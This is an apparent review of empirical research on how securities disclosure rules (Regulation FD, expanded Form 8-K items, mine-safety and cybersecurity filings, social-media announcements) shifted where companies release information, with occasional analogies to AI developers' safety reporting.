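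Companies used some channels more after the ban. One wire service carried 11,000 corporate webcasts between October 2000 and April 2001, up from 3,000 in the same months a year earlier, and its count of earnings guidance releases rose more than tenfold. Companies liked Form 8-K least. They relied mainly on press releases, partly because stock exchange rules required them.

Information that a company releases publicly may still reach few people. SABEW, a society of business journalists, collected comments on the proposed rule, in which an editor at the *Baltimore Sun* warned that companies could use open web conferences to make "announcements that no one will know about". Unger found that more investors listened to recordings of calls than listened live, but many companies deleted the recordings within a week or a month.

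Analysts also complained that company officials read from scripts and gave the same standard answer to different questions, and that legal departments began vetoing meetings. Some companies stopped returning an analyst firm's routine questionnaire, which asked only for general background. The share of companies willing to review an analyst's earnings model fell from 81% to 53%. Evidence on face-to-face meetings is mixed. In the investor relations survey, 80% of companies said they still held them, but the share of lawyers who said most of their clients did so fell from 77% to 27%.

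### Opening the conference calls

Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller (2004) used a better comparison than most studies. They compared companies that had restricted their conference calls to selected listeners with companies that had already let anyone listen. The rule forced only the first group to open its calls, while changes in the wider market affected both.

They found that the rule made managers slightly less likely to keep holding calls and had a small effect on when they held them. They found no evidence that companies disclosed less during the calls. After the rule, individual investors traded more and prices became more volatile around the calls of companies that had previously kept them closed, compared with companies whose calls had already been open.

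One would expect more individual trading if the information reached more people. The extra volatility is harder to interpret, because it could mean that inexperienced investors were overreacting, or that news which used to leak out gradually now reached the market all at once.

Before the rule, the companies had chosen whether to open their calls. *Open Versus Closed Conference Calls* (2003), an earlier paper by the same researchers, linked that choice to the kind of investors a company had and, to some degree, to the complexity of its finances. The two groups might therefore have diverged after 2000 even without the rule. The study also covers only what happened around the calls, so it would not show whether a company had kept its calls just as informative but ended the private conversations it used to hold between them.

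### Public guidance or silence

*Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation* (Wang, 2007) develops a measure of which companies had relied on private earnings guidance and follows what they did after the ban on selective disclosure. Policymakers had hoped that these companies would give the same guidance publicly, but about half gave no public guidance.

The information available about the silent companies deteriorated significantly, but on average this did not happen to companies that moved to public guidance. As disclosure theory predicts, companies were more likely to be silent when publishing would have helped competitors more and when outsiders were already well informed.

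This is the most direct evidence that closing a private channel can cause information to be lost as well as moved to other channels. But Wang had to infer which companies gave private guidance because it can't be observed, and a company wrongly classified as giving it would be counted as having stopped. Companies also chose how to respond to the ban, and those that stopped giving guidance may have had worse prospects or less predictable earnings, which would have made them harder to forecast whatever they disclosed.

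### Small companies lost analysts

Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, examined companies on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ from 1997 to 2002. They compared small companies (below the median size) with big ones (the largest fifth). After the rule, small companies lost 17% of their analyst following on average, while big ones gained 7%. Big companies became almost twice as likely to announce earnings news ahead of schedule, but small companies did not significantly increase such announcements.

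After the ban, analysts' forecasts for small companies became less accurate, and these companies' share prices moved more when they announced results. Their cost of capital, the return investors demand for holding the shares, also rose. The cost of capital for big companies did not change significantly.

Two further comparisons support the researchers' explanation that small companies had relied on private conversations to attract analysts. The cost of capital rose for small companies that lost all their analysts but not for those that had never had any. Companies with more intangible assets, which the researchers used as a sign of complexity, lost more analysts than others of similar size. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a public announcement is a poor substitute for a long conversation when the information is complicated. The same may be true of AI safety test results, which are hard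 to interpret without asking questions.

However, the study sorted companies by their average size over the whole period, including the two years after the rule. A company whose shares collapsed in 2001 was therefore more likely to count as small, and analysts tend to drop companies whose shares collapse. Some of the coverage lost by small companies could come from this sorting rather than from the rule.

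In the February 2001 investor relations survey that Unger cited, only one of 577 companies said it had lost analyst coverage because of the rule. But the survey came four months after the rule took effect, and a company may not know why an analyst has stopped covering it.

### Credit rating agencies as exempt recipients

The SEC exempted credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, from Regulation FD. It did so because the agencies publish their ratings and because it knew of no selective disclosure involving them. If information moves to whoever may still receive it, the agencies should have benefited from the regulation.

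Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, measured how share prices reacted when agencies changed a company's credit rating. Prices moved much more after the rule took effect than before, for both upgrades and downgrades.

The study shows that the agencies' advantage over other outsiders grew, but not that companies redirected information to them. Companies may have begun telling the agencies more, or the agencies may have learned the same as before while analysts learned less, which would also have made a rating change contain more news for the market.

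Congress removed the exemption for credit rating agencies in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, so researchers could also study the effect of ending it. The agencies expected no change because Regulation FD does not name them in its list of restricted recipients, and because they already had confidentiality agreements with the companies they rated, and such agreements qualify for a separate exemption.

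In *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung examine the period from 2006 to 2014 and report that downgrades became more likely to come in the days just after a company's earnings announcement once the exemption ended. They infer that companies had become less willing to share bad news privately, so the agencies waited for the public figures. If so, ending the exemption made downgrades less timely, contrary to the act's aim of better ratings.

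The Dodd-Frank Act also made agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings, which could have led them to wait for published results even if companies told them as much as before. The years before the repeal also include the financial crisis, when agencies had unusual reasons to downgrade companies quickly.

Together, the two studies make it likely that the exemption was valuable to the agencies. It remains unproven whether banning companies from telling one group leads them to tell another group more.

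### What else changed between 2000 and 2002

Between August 2000 and April 2001, American exchanges switched from quoting share prices in sixteenths of a dollar to quoting them in cents. This change, known as decimalization, narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Economists also use that gap as a sign of unequal information, so researchers could easily mistake the effect of decimalization for an effect of Regulation FD. Traders also began splitting large orders into smaller ones, which makes it harder to identify trades by individual investors from their size.

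Meanwhile, the technology boom ended. The NASDAQ Composite index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Companies with poor prospects had less to say, and brokerages had less reason to pay analysts to follow small companies.

According to the review by Gomes and colleagues, the early studies agree that companies made more voluntary public disclosures after the rule. They disagree about whether analysts' forecasts became less accurate, whether forecasts diverged more and whether trading costs rose or fell. Some found that prices became less volatile around earnings announcements, but in Gomes and colleagues' own sample, small companies' prices became more volatile.

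Figures in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) show how much the market background matters. The paper measures how far share prices moved, in either direction, around the publication of analysts' forecasts and recommendations. In the year before Regulation FD, the average share moved 2.71% on an ordinary day and an extra 0.14 percentage points around an analyst's report. From the rule's start until August 2005, the extra movement averaged 0.09 points. Taken alone, this drop suggests that analysts' reports had lost about a third of their information.

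Ordinary daily movement also fell, to 1.95%. As a share of ordinary movement, the extra movement around analysts' reports fell only from 5.2% to 4.6%, so much of the apparent loss could come from a calmer market.

The table shows which findings are most exposed to these two changes.

| Finding | Main comparison | Could decimalization or the market fall explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies published more guidance and opened more calls (several studies) | Before the rule | Unlikely to explain the whole increase, but open calls were already spreading |
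| Formerly closed calls lost little content (Bushee and colleagues) | Calls that were already open | Unlikely, since both groups faced the same market |
| About half of private guiders went silent (Wang) | Private guiders that went public | Partly, because companies may stop forecasting in a downturn |
| Small companies lost analysts and paid more for capital (Gomes and colleagues) | Big companies | Yes, if the downturn hit small companies harder |
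| Trading costs changed (conflicting studies) | Before the rule | Yes, because decimalization changed them directly |
| Rating changes moved share prices more (Jorion and colleagues) | Before the rule | Partly, because investors may react more strongly in a falling market |

Public disclosure clearly increased, but it is not established how much of the increase the rule caused. There is fairly strong evidence that opening conference calls to the public did little harm to their content. The loss to small companies is plausible and would be important if real, but comparing them with big companies cannot separate the rule's effect from the effect of the boom ending.

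### The Siebel ruling

Companies kept meeting privately with analysts after 2000, and the SEC's attempt to police one set of these meetings led to the most useful later test of the ban on selective disclosure.

On 30 April 2003 Kenneth Goldman, finance chief of the software company Siebel Systems, met the investment firm Alliance Capital and spoke at an invitation-only dinner hosted by the bank Morgan Stanley. Siebel's public statements had been gloomy, but according to the SEC, Goldman was noticeably more positive in private about business activity and likely sales. Two Alliance fund managers promptly ordered 114,200 Siebel shares, though their funds had held none for about a year. A Morgan Stanley trader told a client that "the body language was positive". Siebel's shares rose 8%, on almost twice the usual volume.

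A federal court in New York dismissed the SEC's case on 1 September 2005. It found Goldman's words equivalent in substance to the company's public statements. The court held that Regulation FD does not stop officials from giving general impressions, optimistic or pessimistic, that they draw from public information. The jump in the share price was relevant but could not by itself prove that Goldman had disclosed anything material.

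The SEC had settled its earlier cases under the rule, so no court had previously ruled on what the rule prohibited. After losing in court, the SEC brought no further case for four years. The threat of enforcement weakened while the text of the rule stayed the same, so Ali and colleagues could study the effect of enforcement separately from that of the text.

The study compared 3,065 stocks in the year before the rule and the year after, including 189 stocks of foreign companies that the rule does not cover. It left out analysts' reports issued just after a company's own announcements, so that the company's news would not distort the result. The extra price movement around the remaining reports more than tripled, from 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points a day, but was still well below the 0.76 points or so that companies' own public announcements produced.

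No similar rise appeared for the foreign companies, or when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the ruling had come on two other dates. However, the difference between foreign and American companies is only just statistically significant. The foreign companies are also a weak comparison, because their ordinary daily price movement rose by 0.18 points in the same period, while that of American companies barely changed.

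Differences among the American companies are more persuasive, because more private disclosure would produce them and a general change in the market would not obviously do so. The increase was larger when an analyst's report mentioned a recent meeting with management, although only about 2% of reports did. It was also larger for reports issued shortly before the company filed a Form 8-K under Regulation FD, and smaller for companies that regularly published guidance.

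The additional information was mainly good news. Ali and colleagues point out that shareholders can sue over optimistic public statements that prove wrong, but rarely sue over private remarks. Managers therefore have a legal reason to be more upbeat in private. In a separate study, Allee and colleagues found signs that bad news leaked too. After the ruling, short-term institutional investors became better at selling before a company's run of rising earnings ended.

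In each of the next four years, analysts' reports remained more informative than before the ruling. The SEC brought a new Regulation FD case in September 2009 and two more in 2010. Over the following year the reports became less informative than before the ruling, and after that there was no significant difference.

Ali and colleagues think renewed enforcement is a likely cause, but say the question needs closer study. The financial crisis is another possible explanation. Ordinary daily price movement was about 50% higher between the ruling and September 2009 than in the year before the ruling, and then fell almost to its earlier level. The rise in 2005 and 2006 came before the crisis, so the evidence that weaker enforcement encouraged private disclosure is better than the evidence that stronger enforcement ended it.

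Similarly, if an attorney general loses the first suit against a developer under the state AI laws, other developers may become less careful even though the law has not changed.

### What the lawyers and investor relations officers said

Ali and colleagues also asked securities lawyers why analysts' reports had become more informative. They invited 307 lawyers at firms that had written about Regulation FD and got 60 usable responses. The lawyers rated five explanations from 0, "not at all likely", to 4, "extremely likely". An unintended increase in implicit communication, such as tone or body language, scored highest at 1.4, and a deliberate increase in explicit communication scored lowest at 0.5.

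Even the explanation the lawyers favored most got a low score. They took the survey in 2020, fifteen years after the ruling, and were told that reports had become more informative before being asked why. They were not asked whether they thought selective disclosure had increased. The survey is therefore better evidence of how a change might have happened than of whether it did.

Three longer interviews are consistent with this. One lawyer recalled telling clients to "kind of relax" after the ruling, because nobody would be examining their tone of voice for hidden meanings. Another still advised giving the same numbers in public and in private. If companies followed both pieces of advice, people in a private meeting might learn something from the speaker's tone even if the transcript contained nothing new.

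*Managing the Narrative* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2016, of 610 investor relations officers, who handle these conversations for American public companies. For conveying their company's message to institutional investors, 88% rated public earnings calls as very important, and over 65% said the same of private phone calls. The officers rated private calls above annual and quarterly reports and published earnings forecasts. Fewer than 2% rated social media as very important.

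About 82% of the officers said their company usually made private "call-backs" to analysts and investors after the public call. Investors with large holdings got priority. About 40% thought private calls between the release of results and the public call were at least somewhat important, though some officers refused to take calls then.

The public calls were less spontaneous than they sounded, because officers wrote scripts, rehearsed answers and valued advance notice of analysts' questions. Some investors hid their interests from competitors by texting questions to an analyst, who asked them as if they were the analyst's own. Outsiders who listen to the whole call cannot tell who is behind each question or what the company tells its largest shareholders afterward.

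Regulation FD still restrained these officers. About 20% said the typical officer refused to answer a question, or answered only part of it, several times a week because of the rule. Another 37% said that several times a week the typical officer gave a full answer only after deciding it was safe. Yet 73% said the typical officer never filed a Form 8-K afterwards to correct a possible violation. This may be because officers rarely break the rule or because they rarely report violations.

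The response rate was 14.5%, which is high for a survey of this kind but low enough that the sample may have missed the most or least cautious officers. Officers also have good reason to describe their profession as careful. The figures on how common private calls are seem more trustworthy than those on compliance, because private calls are legal and respondents had little reason to hide them.

### Missing filings

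*Selective Private Disclosure* (Duke University, 2023), by the accounting researcher Anthony Joffre, uses missing filings to look for hidden private disclosure. Joffre collected 176,124 filings that more than 9,000 companies made from 2005 to 2020 under the Form 8-K item specifically for Regulation FD disclosures. In 44.8% of cases, a company made no such filing for a whole year. Companies that filed nothing in one year usually filed nothing in the next.

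Missing filings are weak evidence of violations. Joffre considers it very unlikely that all these companies had nothing to report, since managers often meet analysts and investors several times a quarter. But managers can hold these meetings without sharing material information, and a company can also satisfy the rule with a press release or an open call, as many did from the start.

Joffre also estimated how many Regulation FD filings each company should make, given the signs of informed trading in its shares, and tested how investors reacted when the actual number differed. Traders who suspect that others know more than they do protect themselves by demanding better prices. They protected themselves more when a company filed more than expected, and also when it filed less. They apparently took extra filings as a sign of more private talk, and missing ones as a sign that the company was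 hiding such talk. When companies with a reputation for credible reporting filed less than expected, traders showed little of this added caution, but they did not become more confident either.

This is some evidence that investors notice silence, which the unraveling argument requires. The evidence depends heavily on Joffre's estimate of the expected number of filings, because an error there could make an ordinary company look secretive. Regulation FD filings make up 15% of all items reported on Form 8-K, and Joffre infers from this that companies disclose at least 15% of their material news privately first. That does not follow, because a company can also use the Regulation FD item to publish news it has told nobody in advance.

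Joffre recommends that companies label every disclosure they make to comply with Regulation FD, whichever channel they use. Regulators could then see more easily which companies hold frequent private meetings but never report having disclosed anything in them.

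## Before-and-after studies of new filing duties

Regulation FD closed a private channel, whereas other rules require companies to disclose more in public filings. Studies of these other rules examine whether a new requirement revealed hidden information or only moved it from another channel, and whether moving it had any effect.

### The 2004 expansion of Form 8-K

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which called for public companies to disclose material changes "on a rapid and current basis". The SEC responded by rewriting Form 8-K. From 23 August 2004, the form covered 22 kinds of event instead of 12, and companies had four business days to report most of them instead of five to fifteen. The SEC had first proposed two days, but many of the 85 letters it received contained objections to that deadline.

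The new items included signing or ending a material agreement, taking on an off-balance-sheet obligation, and warning investors not to rely on earlier accounts. Companies had often waited until their quarterly or annual reports to disclose such events. *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* (Heitz, Narayanamoorthy and Zekhnini, 2020) reports that over 20% of the companies in one earlier sample had waited more than 220 days to file material contracts.

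Lerman and Livnat (2008), in *The New Form 8-K Disclosures*, examined about 120,000 filings from 2005 and 2006. More than half contained new or greatly expanded items, and nearly 95% met the deadline. In a 1993 sample they cite, a quarter of filings missed the deadlines, which were longer then.

The 95% figure covers only events that companies reported. Events they never reported are not counted as late filings, so compliance may have been lower. A third of the on-time filings for mandatory items came on the last permitted day.

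### Less guidance from companies that filed more

Guidance is a company's voluntary public forecast, usually of its earnings. In *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, Noh, So and Weber (2019) found that companies filing more 8-Ks tended to give less guidance, and that this relation became stronger after the 2004 expansion. They concluded that managers treat the two as substitutes.

Noh and her colleagues also needed to know which companies the rule affected most, because a simple comparison of the years before and after 2004 would reflect everything else that changed. According to Heitz and colleagues, Noh's team counted the material contracts that each company had attached to its quarterly and annual reports, instead of to an 8-K, before the rule. A company with many such contracts would have to file many more 8-Ks afterward.

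Financial trouble could also explain why companies that file more 8-Ks give less guidance. A company that is losing contracts and executives has more events to report, and it may also stop forecasting because it can't predict its earnings. Noh and colleagues found that 8-Ks increased as profits fell. After 2004, however, the link between 8-Ks and falling profits weakened while the link between 8-Ks and reduced guidance strengthened. This is the best reason to take the substitution explanation seriously, because if trouble had caused both links, one would expect them to weaken together.

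The type of news that moved into 8-Ks also matches the change in the rules. Before 2004, the filing requirements and SEC enforcement concentrated on bad news. The expansion brought more good news into 8-Ks, and Heitz and colleagues report that 8-Ks then replaced good-news guidance more than bad-news guidance.

Other explanations for the cuts in guidance are harder to dismiss. Late in 2004, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also began requiring audits of larger companies' internal controls, which may have made their lawyers more cautious about forecasts. Companies with many material contracts probably differ from others in size, growth and industry, and might have cut guidance because of those differences.

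An 8-K can contain required news, voluntary news or both, so the results of a study that counts 8-Ks depend on how the researchers sort the form's items. In *Measuring Disclosure Using 8-K Filings*, He and Plumlee (2019) treated three items as voluntary: earnings results, Regulation FD disclosures and "other events". Some of the material filed under these items is guidance. They built four measures of voluntary disclosure from 260,880 company-quarters and found that even highly correlated measures could lead to different conclusions.

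Some researchers argue that required and voluntary disclosure complement each other. Small (2010) introduced a paper built on the "confirmation hypothesis", in which audited accounts and managers' voluntary disclosures support each other. An audited earnings figure lets investors check last year's forecast, which makes the next forecast more believable. An 8-K announcing a new contract doesn't provide that check, so the hypothesis could hold for audited accounts while 8-Ks still displace guidance.

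If managers replaced guidance with 8-K filings, investors would not get the same information. An 8-K about a contract reports a past event, whereas guidance gives managers' expectations of how the contract will affect earnings. Given the reasons theorists offer for substitution, a manager may find the 8-K an adequate replacement even when investors do not.

### Price reactions at earnings dates and 8-K dates

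Shares in American companies used to earn more, on average, in weeks when the companies announced their earnings. A common explanation for this "earnings announcement premium" is that investors wanted extra return for holding a share while awaiting important news. From 1994 to 2003, announcing companies returned 0.43 percentage points more a week than other companies. Heitz and colleagues found that the difference was practically zero after 2004. Over the same period, returns in weeks when companies filed an 8-K rose by 0.32 points.

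The researchers argue that investors now get the news earlier, through 8-Ks. Shares that rose more around a company's 8-Ks during a quarter rose less when it announced its earnings. This relation disappeared when the researchers instead used share price changes from the week or two before each 8-K. The earnings-announcement premium also persisted in nine other countries that had not made a similar change. In Britain, for example, it fell only from 1.14 points to 0.88.

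Companies that rarely filed 8-Ks, before or after 2004, also lost the premium. Heitz and her co-authors attribute this to a change in what investors could infer when a company filed nothing. Before the rule, the company might have had no news or might have been holding news for its quarterly report. Afterward, investors could assume that nothing important had happened. If they are right, a filing duty informs investors even about companies with nothing to file, provided that investors believe companies are obeying it.

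But any change that affected all American companies around 2004 could have produced the same pattern. The SEC also reformed trading rules at about that time, and Heitz and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effects of the two reforms by timing alone.

The size of price moves in either direction, unlike the average return, indicates how much news earnings announcements contain. Compared with ordinary weeks, prices moved more around these announcements after 2004 than before. They should have moved less if 8-Ks had taken news out of the announcements. Lerman and Livnat similarly found that trading volume and price volatility increased around quarterly and annual reports. They suggest that investors learn of an event from an 8-K and then need the later report to see how it affected the company's finances.

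The timing of some news clearly changed, but the evidence does not show that the older reports lost their value, and the evidence on price movements suggests they did not.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about financial firms. He said that companies did not have to disclose their safety records publicly, although the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had published every mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000.

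The new section required companies registered with the SEC to copy much of this into their filings. Their quarterly and annual reports had to list each mine's severe safety citations, proposed penalties, deaths and legal actions. A company that received an "imminent danger order", which requires miners to leave the affected area, had to file an 8-K within four business days. There was no materiality threshold, so companies had to report this information even when it wouldn't matter to investors. In that respect, the duty resembles the AI safety laws more than most securities rules do.

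*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) treats the requirement to include mine-safety records in SEC filings as an unusually clean test of a disclosure channel. Most disclosure laws make new facts public, so researchers can't tell whether a change in behavior came from the facts or from where they were published. Here the facts were already public, because MSHA usually posted inspection results within 24 hours, sooner than they appeared in SEC filings.

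The comparison group was mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Their records stayed on the MSHA website but did not appear in any SEC filing. The researchers compared how the two groups changed between 2002 and 2013, allowing for permanent differences between mines and for anything that affected all mines in a given year.

| Outcome | Mines with the new duty | Other mines | Change relative to other mines |
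|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per inspection hour | 2,726 | 23,533 | −11% |
| Injuries per hour worked | 2,168 | 8,321 | −13% |
| Tons of coal per hour worked | Coal mines only, from 2006 | Coal mines only, from 2006 | −7.1% |

The injury figure covers deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week. Mines with the new duty averaged 1.45 of these for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A 13% reduction is therefore roughly one fewer such injury a year for every 500 workers.

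The improvement came with lower productivity at coal mines. Christensen and colleagues estimated that this raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue, assuming wages of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton. The abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but that fall was much larger. These figures come from the working paper. The version published a year later, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), reports changes in the same directions.

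Citations might have fallen because inspectors went easier on mines whose citations would now appear in financial reports. If inspectors had downgraded severe violations to minor ones, minor citations should have increased, but those fell too. Injuries this serious are also difficult to hide, and failing to report one can bring a prison sentence.

Public anger after the disaster could have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at the MINER Act of 2006, which Congress passed after two accidents in West Virginia and which applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded in much the same way. They also followed similar trends before 2010, including during the financial crisis. One earlier episode cannot rule out a different reaction in 2010, but it makes the filing duty the more likely cause.

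Copying public records into annual reports could matter because few people visited the MSHA website, which ranked about 54,500th among American sites in 2015. The site also organized records by mine, often under the name of a subsidiary. For example, it listed the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming under the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of that company and was itself owned by Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate. The new duty put the mine's citations in Berkshire's annual report.

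The test therefore isolates the channel well but not perfectly. Before 2010 an outsider could not easily compile a list of all the mines a company owned, so the filings added some information about which company was responsible for which mine. They also required senior executives to certify reports that contained the safety record, and some may have examined it closely for the first time. The study cannot separate these effects from the effect of a larger audience.

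The study does show that investors reacted to the filing. Before the rule, share prices did not move detectably in the five trading days after MSHA issued an imminent danger order. After the rule, they fell by 0.7% on average when an 8-K accompanied the order. Prices fell by about 2% over two days after a company's first such 8-K, and by about 0.6% after later ones. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more in quarters with such an 8-K, and funds that advertised socially responsible investing apparently cut theirs the most.

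These market results are weaker than the safety results. Several pass only a lenient statistical test. Also, 114 of the 151 companies never filed an imminent-danger 8-K in the period studied, so any pressure on them must have come from the quarterly and annual reports or from the fear of having to file an 8-K. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to private firms, which have no share price to protect.

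Like the mine records before 2010, a safety report on an AI developer's website is open to anyone, but investors may not look at it. The mining evidence suggests that repeating the report's main facts in an SEC filing could affect a publicly traded developer's conduct, even though the public would learn nothing new.

### The cybersecurity incident item

In July 2023 the SEC adopted two cybersecurity disclosure duties. Companies must describe how they manage cybersecurity risk in a new section of their annual reports, Item 1C. They must also report a cybersecurity incident under the new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. Most companies had to comply with the 8-K item from 18 December 2023.

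The filing deadline is counted from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, but the company may not delay that decision unreasonably. A company that does not yet know how serious a breach is can wait to file, or it can report the breach immediately under Item 8.01, the general item for "other events".

Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024) notes that in many filings under Item 1.05 during its first five months, companies stated that they had not yet determined that the incident was material. They may have preferred to use the required item too soon rather than be accused of using it too late.

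SEC staff thought investors would be confused if companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not judged material. In a May 2024 statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), the director of the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to report such incidents under a different item, such as 8.01, and to file again under Item 1.05 within four business days if they later found the incident material. He stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports, and that companies judging materiality should consider harm to reputation and customer relationships as well as financial loss. The statement has no legal force.

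If companies followed this advice, the number of Item 1.05 filings would fall after May 2024 even if they kept reporting the same incidents. Someone counting only that item could mistake the change of label for growing secrecy. A fair comparison would track incidents across Items 1.05 and 8.01 and check how many of those first reported under Item 8.01 later turned out to be serious.

Even a filing under Item 1.05 can come long after the event. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) cites the case of AT&T, which learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its customers' call logs but did not file its 8-K until 12 July. The Justice Department had approved delays under an exception for national security and public safety. A dedicated item for AI incidents, which some people have proposed, would also need rules on when the filing period starts, who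 can delay a filing, and where to report an uncertain case.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the annual duty by analyzing 3,440 of the first Item 1C sections, from reports filed in 2024. Most of the content was new rather than moved from the risk factors or other parts of the report. Yet share prices, downloads of the filings and questions on earnings calls showed minimal response.

Investors may have found the sections uninformative, or may already have learned what mattered from 8-Ks and other timely news. Some evidence suggests the first explanation. Larger companies wrote differently from smaller ones, and companies wrote much like their peers. But a history of cyber incidents made no difference to the length, repetitiveness or specificity of what a company wrote, although a company that had suffered a breach would be expected to have more to say.

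Vagueness may also be prudent. Before the SEC adopted the rule, business groups warned that detailed accounts of a company's defenses would help attackers. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that companies usually withhold details for fear of competitors, but that fear of hackers matters more here, so a less specific section can reflect good security. AI developers can make the same argument about how they protect model weights, so it is hard for a reader to tell caution from evasion. Industry experts the two researchers consulted thought the rule's main benefit was making companies document their own procedures.

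### Filings under the wrong label

Item labels help readers decide which filings to open. A company can also use them to make a required filing less conspicuous. The SEC's instructions for Form 8-K run to 24 pages, but only 64 words concern "other events", according to Harbert Magazine (2025).

Bird, Karolyi and Ma (2016), in *Strategic Disclosure Misclassification*, trained software to predict from a filing's wording which item it belonged under. They focused on filings that companies had labeled "other events" but whose text resembled filings under a more specific item. By this test, companies misclassified 17% of disclosures, most often material agreements, the contracts and departures of executives and directors, and delisting notices.

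Misclassified filings were public and on time, but they attracted 45% less search traffic on EDGAR, and share prices moved 0.79 percentage points less in response. Companies were more likely to misclassify bad news, and to do so when the market was paying close attention.

The 17% is an estimate of how often companies and the software chose different labels. Nobody had a list of correct labels, and some events fall between two items. A company may also file a small contract under "other events" because it believes the contract is not material. Such filings would attract fewer readers and move prices less because the news was minor. The pattern with bad news is harder to explain innocently, so it is better evidence that some companies choose the label to avoid attention.

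This finding complicates SEC staff's advice on cyber incidents. Reporting uncertain cases under Item 8.01 keeps Item 1.05 meaningful, but Item 8.01 is also the label readers are most inclined to skip.

Companies can also draw attention away from a filing by releasing unrelated news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (2022) describes a study of whether companies issue unrelated press releases when they have to file a negative 8-K. The study covered close to 50,000 filings from 2005 to 2018. According to Roddel's summary, *Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings* (2023), it concluded that companies do this strategically.

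Segal and Segal (2016) found that companies, especially those with traded shares, tended to file bad news after trading hours, but found no evidence that this fooled investors. Professional investors are unlikely to miss an evening filing, since it is still available the next morning under its proper label. A misleading label can cause readers who search or filter by item to miss a filing, which may be why Bird and his colleagues found an effect and Segal and Segal did not.

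### Leaving the reporting system

A company can escape a filing duty by leaving the group of companies it applies to. In the United States, a company not listed on an exchange can generally stop reporting to the SEC once it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record. Lawyers call this "going dark". Shares held through a broker usually count under the broker's name, so a company with thousands of investors can fall below that number. Its shares may continue to trade informally after it stops reporting.

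The number of companies leaving the public reporting system jumped after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made reporting more expensive. The act was not the only cause, because many of these companies were in financial distress and had reason to cut costs anyway.

Mine owners could stop reporting a dangerous mine's record by selling the mine to a private company, which would leave the miners no safer. Christensen and colleagues checked for this and found that registered companies did not sell the most frequently cited tenth of mines to private owners more often after the rule. These companies did become about 4% more likely, relative to other owners, to close a mine in the tenth with the most injuries, which ends the danger as well as the reporting.

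## Observational studies of where companies announce news and who reads it

Regulation FD and the mine-safety duty took effect on known dates, so researchers could compare companies before and after. Many studies of disclosure channels have no such date. The researchers record where companies put their news, how share prices moved and how many people opened the document, but the companies chose the channel themselves. A strong price reaction on one channel may therefore reflect the kind of news managers put there rather than an effect of the channel. These studies also cannot establish that one channel replaced another, because nobody knows where a company would have announced the same news if the channel had not existed.

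Observational studies are still the main source of evidence on channels that no rule forced companies to use, such as social media, and on how many people read official filings.

### The Netflix post and the SEC's 2013 guidance

On 3 July 2012 Reed Hastings, chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that monthly viewing had exceeded a billion hours for the first time. In January the company had reported two billion hours for a quarter, so the new figure implied growth of nearly 50%. The SEC (2013) found that Hastings had not consulted the company's finance chief, lawyers or investor relations staff, and that Netflix issued no press release or Form 8-K about the record.

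More than 200,000 people subscribed to the page, including analysts, shareholders and reporters, but the news reached the market slowly. A technology blog reported it about an hour later. Netflix sent the post to several reporters around then, and several articles in the mainstream financial press appeared only after the market closed. The shares rose from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the end of the next trading day, though they had already been rising that morning.

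SEC staff notified Netflix and Hastings in December 2012 that they intended to recommend enforcement action, according to JD Supra. In April 2013 the SEC decided not to take any, and published guidance instead. The guidance allowed companies to announce material news on social media if the channel they used was a "recognized channel of distribution", the test the SEC had set for company websites in 2008. That depends mainly on whether the company has told investors where it will publish such news. An executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify without advance notice, however many followers it has.

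The SEC reasoned that without notice of which channels a company would use, investors would have to keep up with an expanding number of possible channels, which it called "a virtually impossible task". The state AI laws partly address this problem by requiring developers to publish safety documents on their own websites, but developers can still announce other safety news wherever they like.

The Netflix case also shows that a true figure can mislead people. Some analysts thought the record might mean subscriber numbers would be at the high end of the company's forecast. Three weeks later Netflix reported numbers at the low end, and its shares fell by a quarter in a day.

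### Original news on Twitter

Few companies gave investors the notice the SEC had asked for. For *Beyond dissemination*, Marshall, Wegner and Zechman (2025) searched the securities filings of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. Only 29 companies had formally named Twitter (now X) as a channel for material news by the end of 2014, and only 57 by the end of 2022. Netflix did so eight days after the SEC's guidance came out. T-Mobile also named the personal account of its chief executive, John Legere.

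In 2022, 1,128 of the companies were posting on Twitter. Of these, 593 had mentioned their accounts in a filing without advising investors to watch those accounts for important news.

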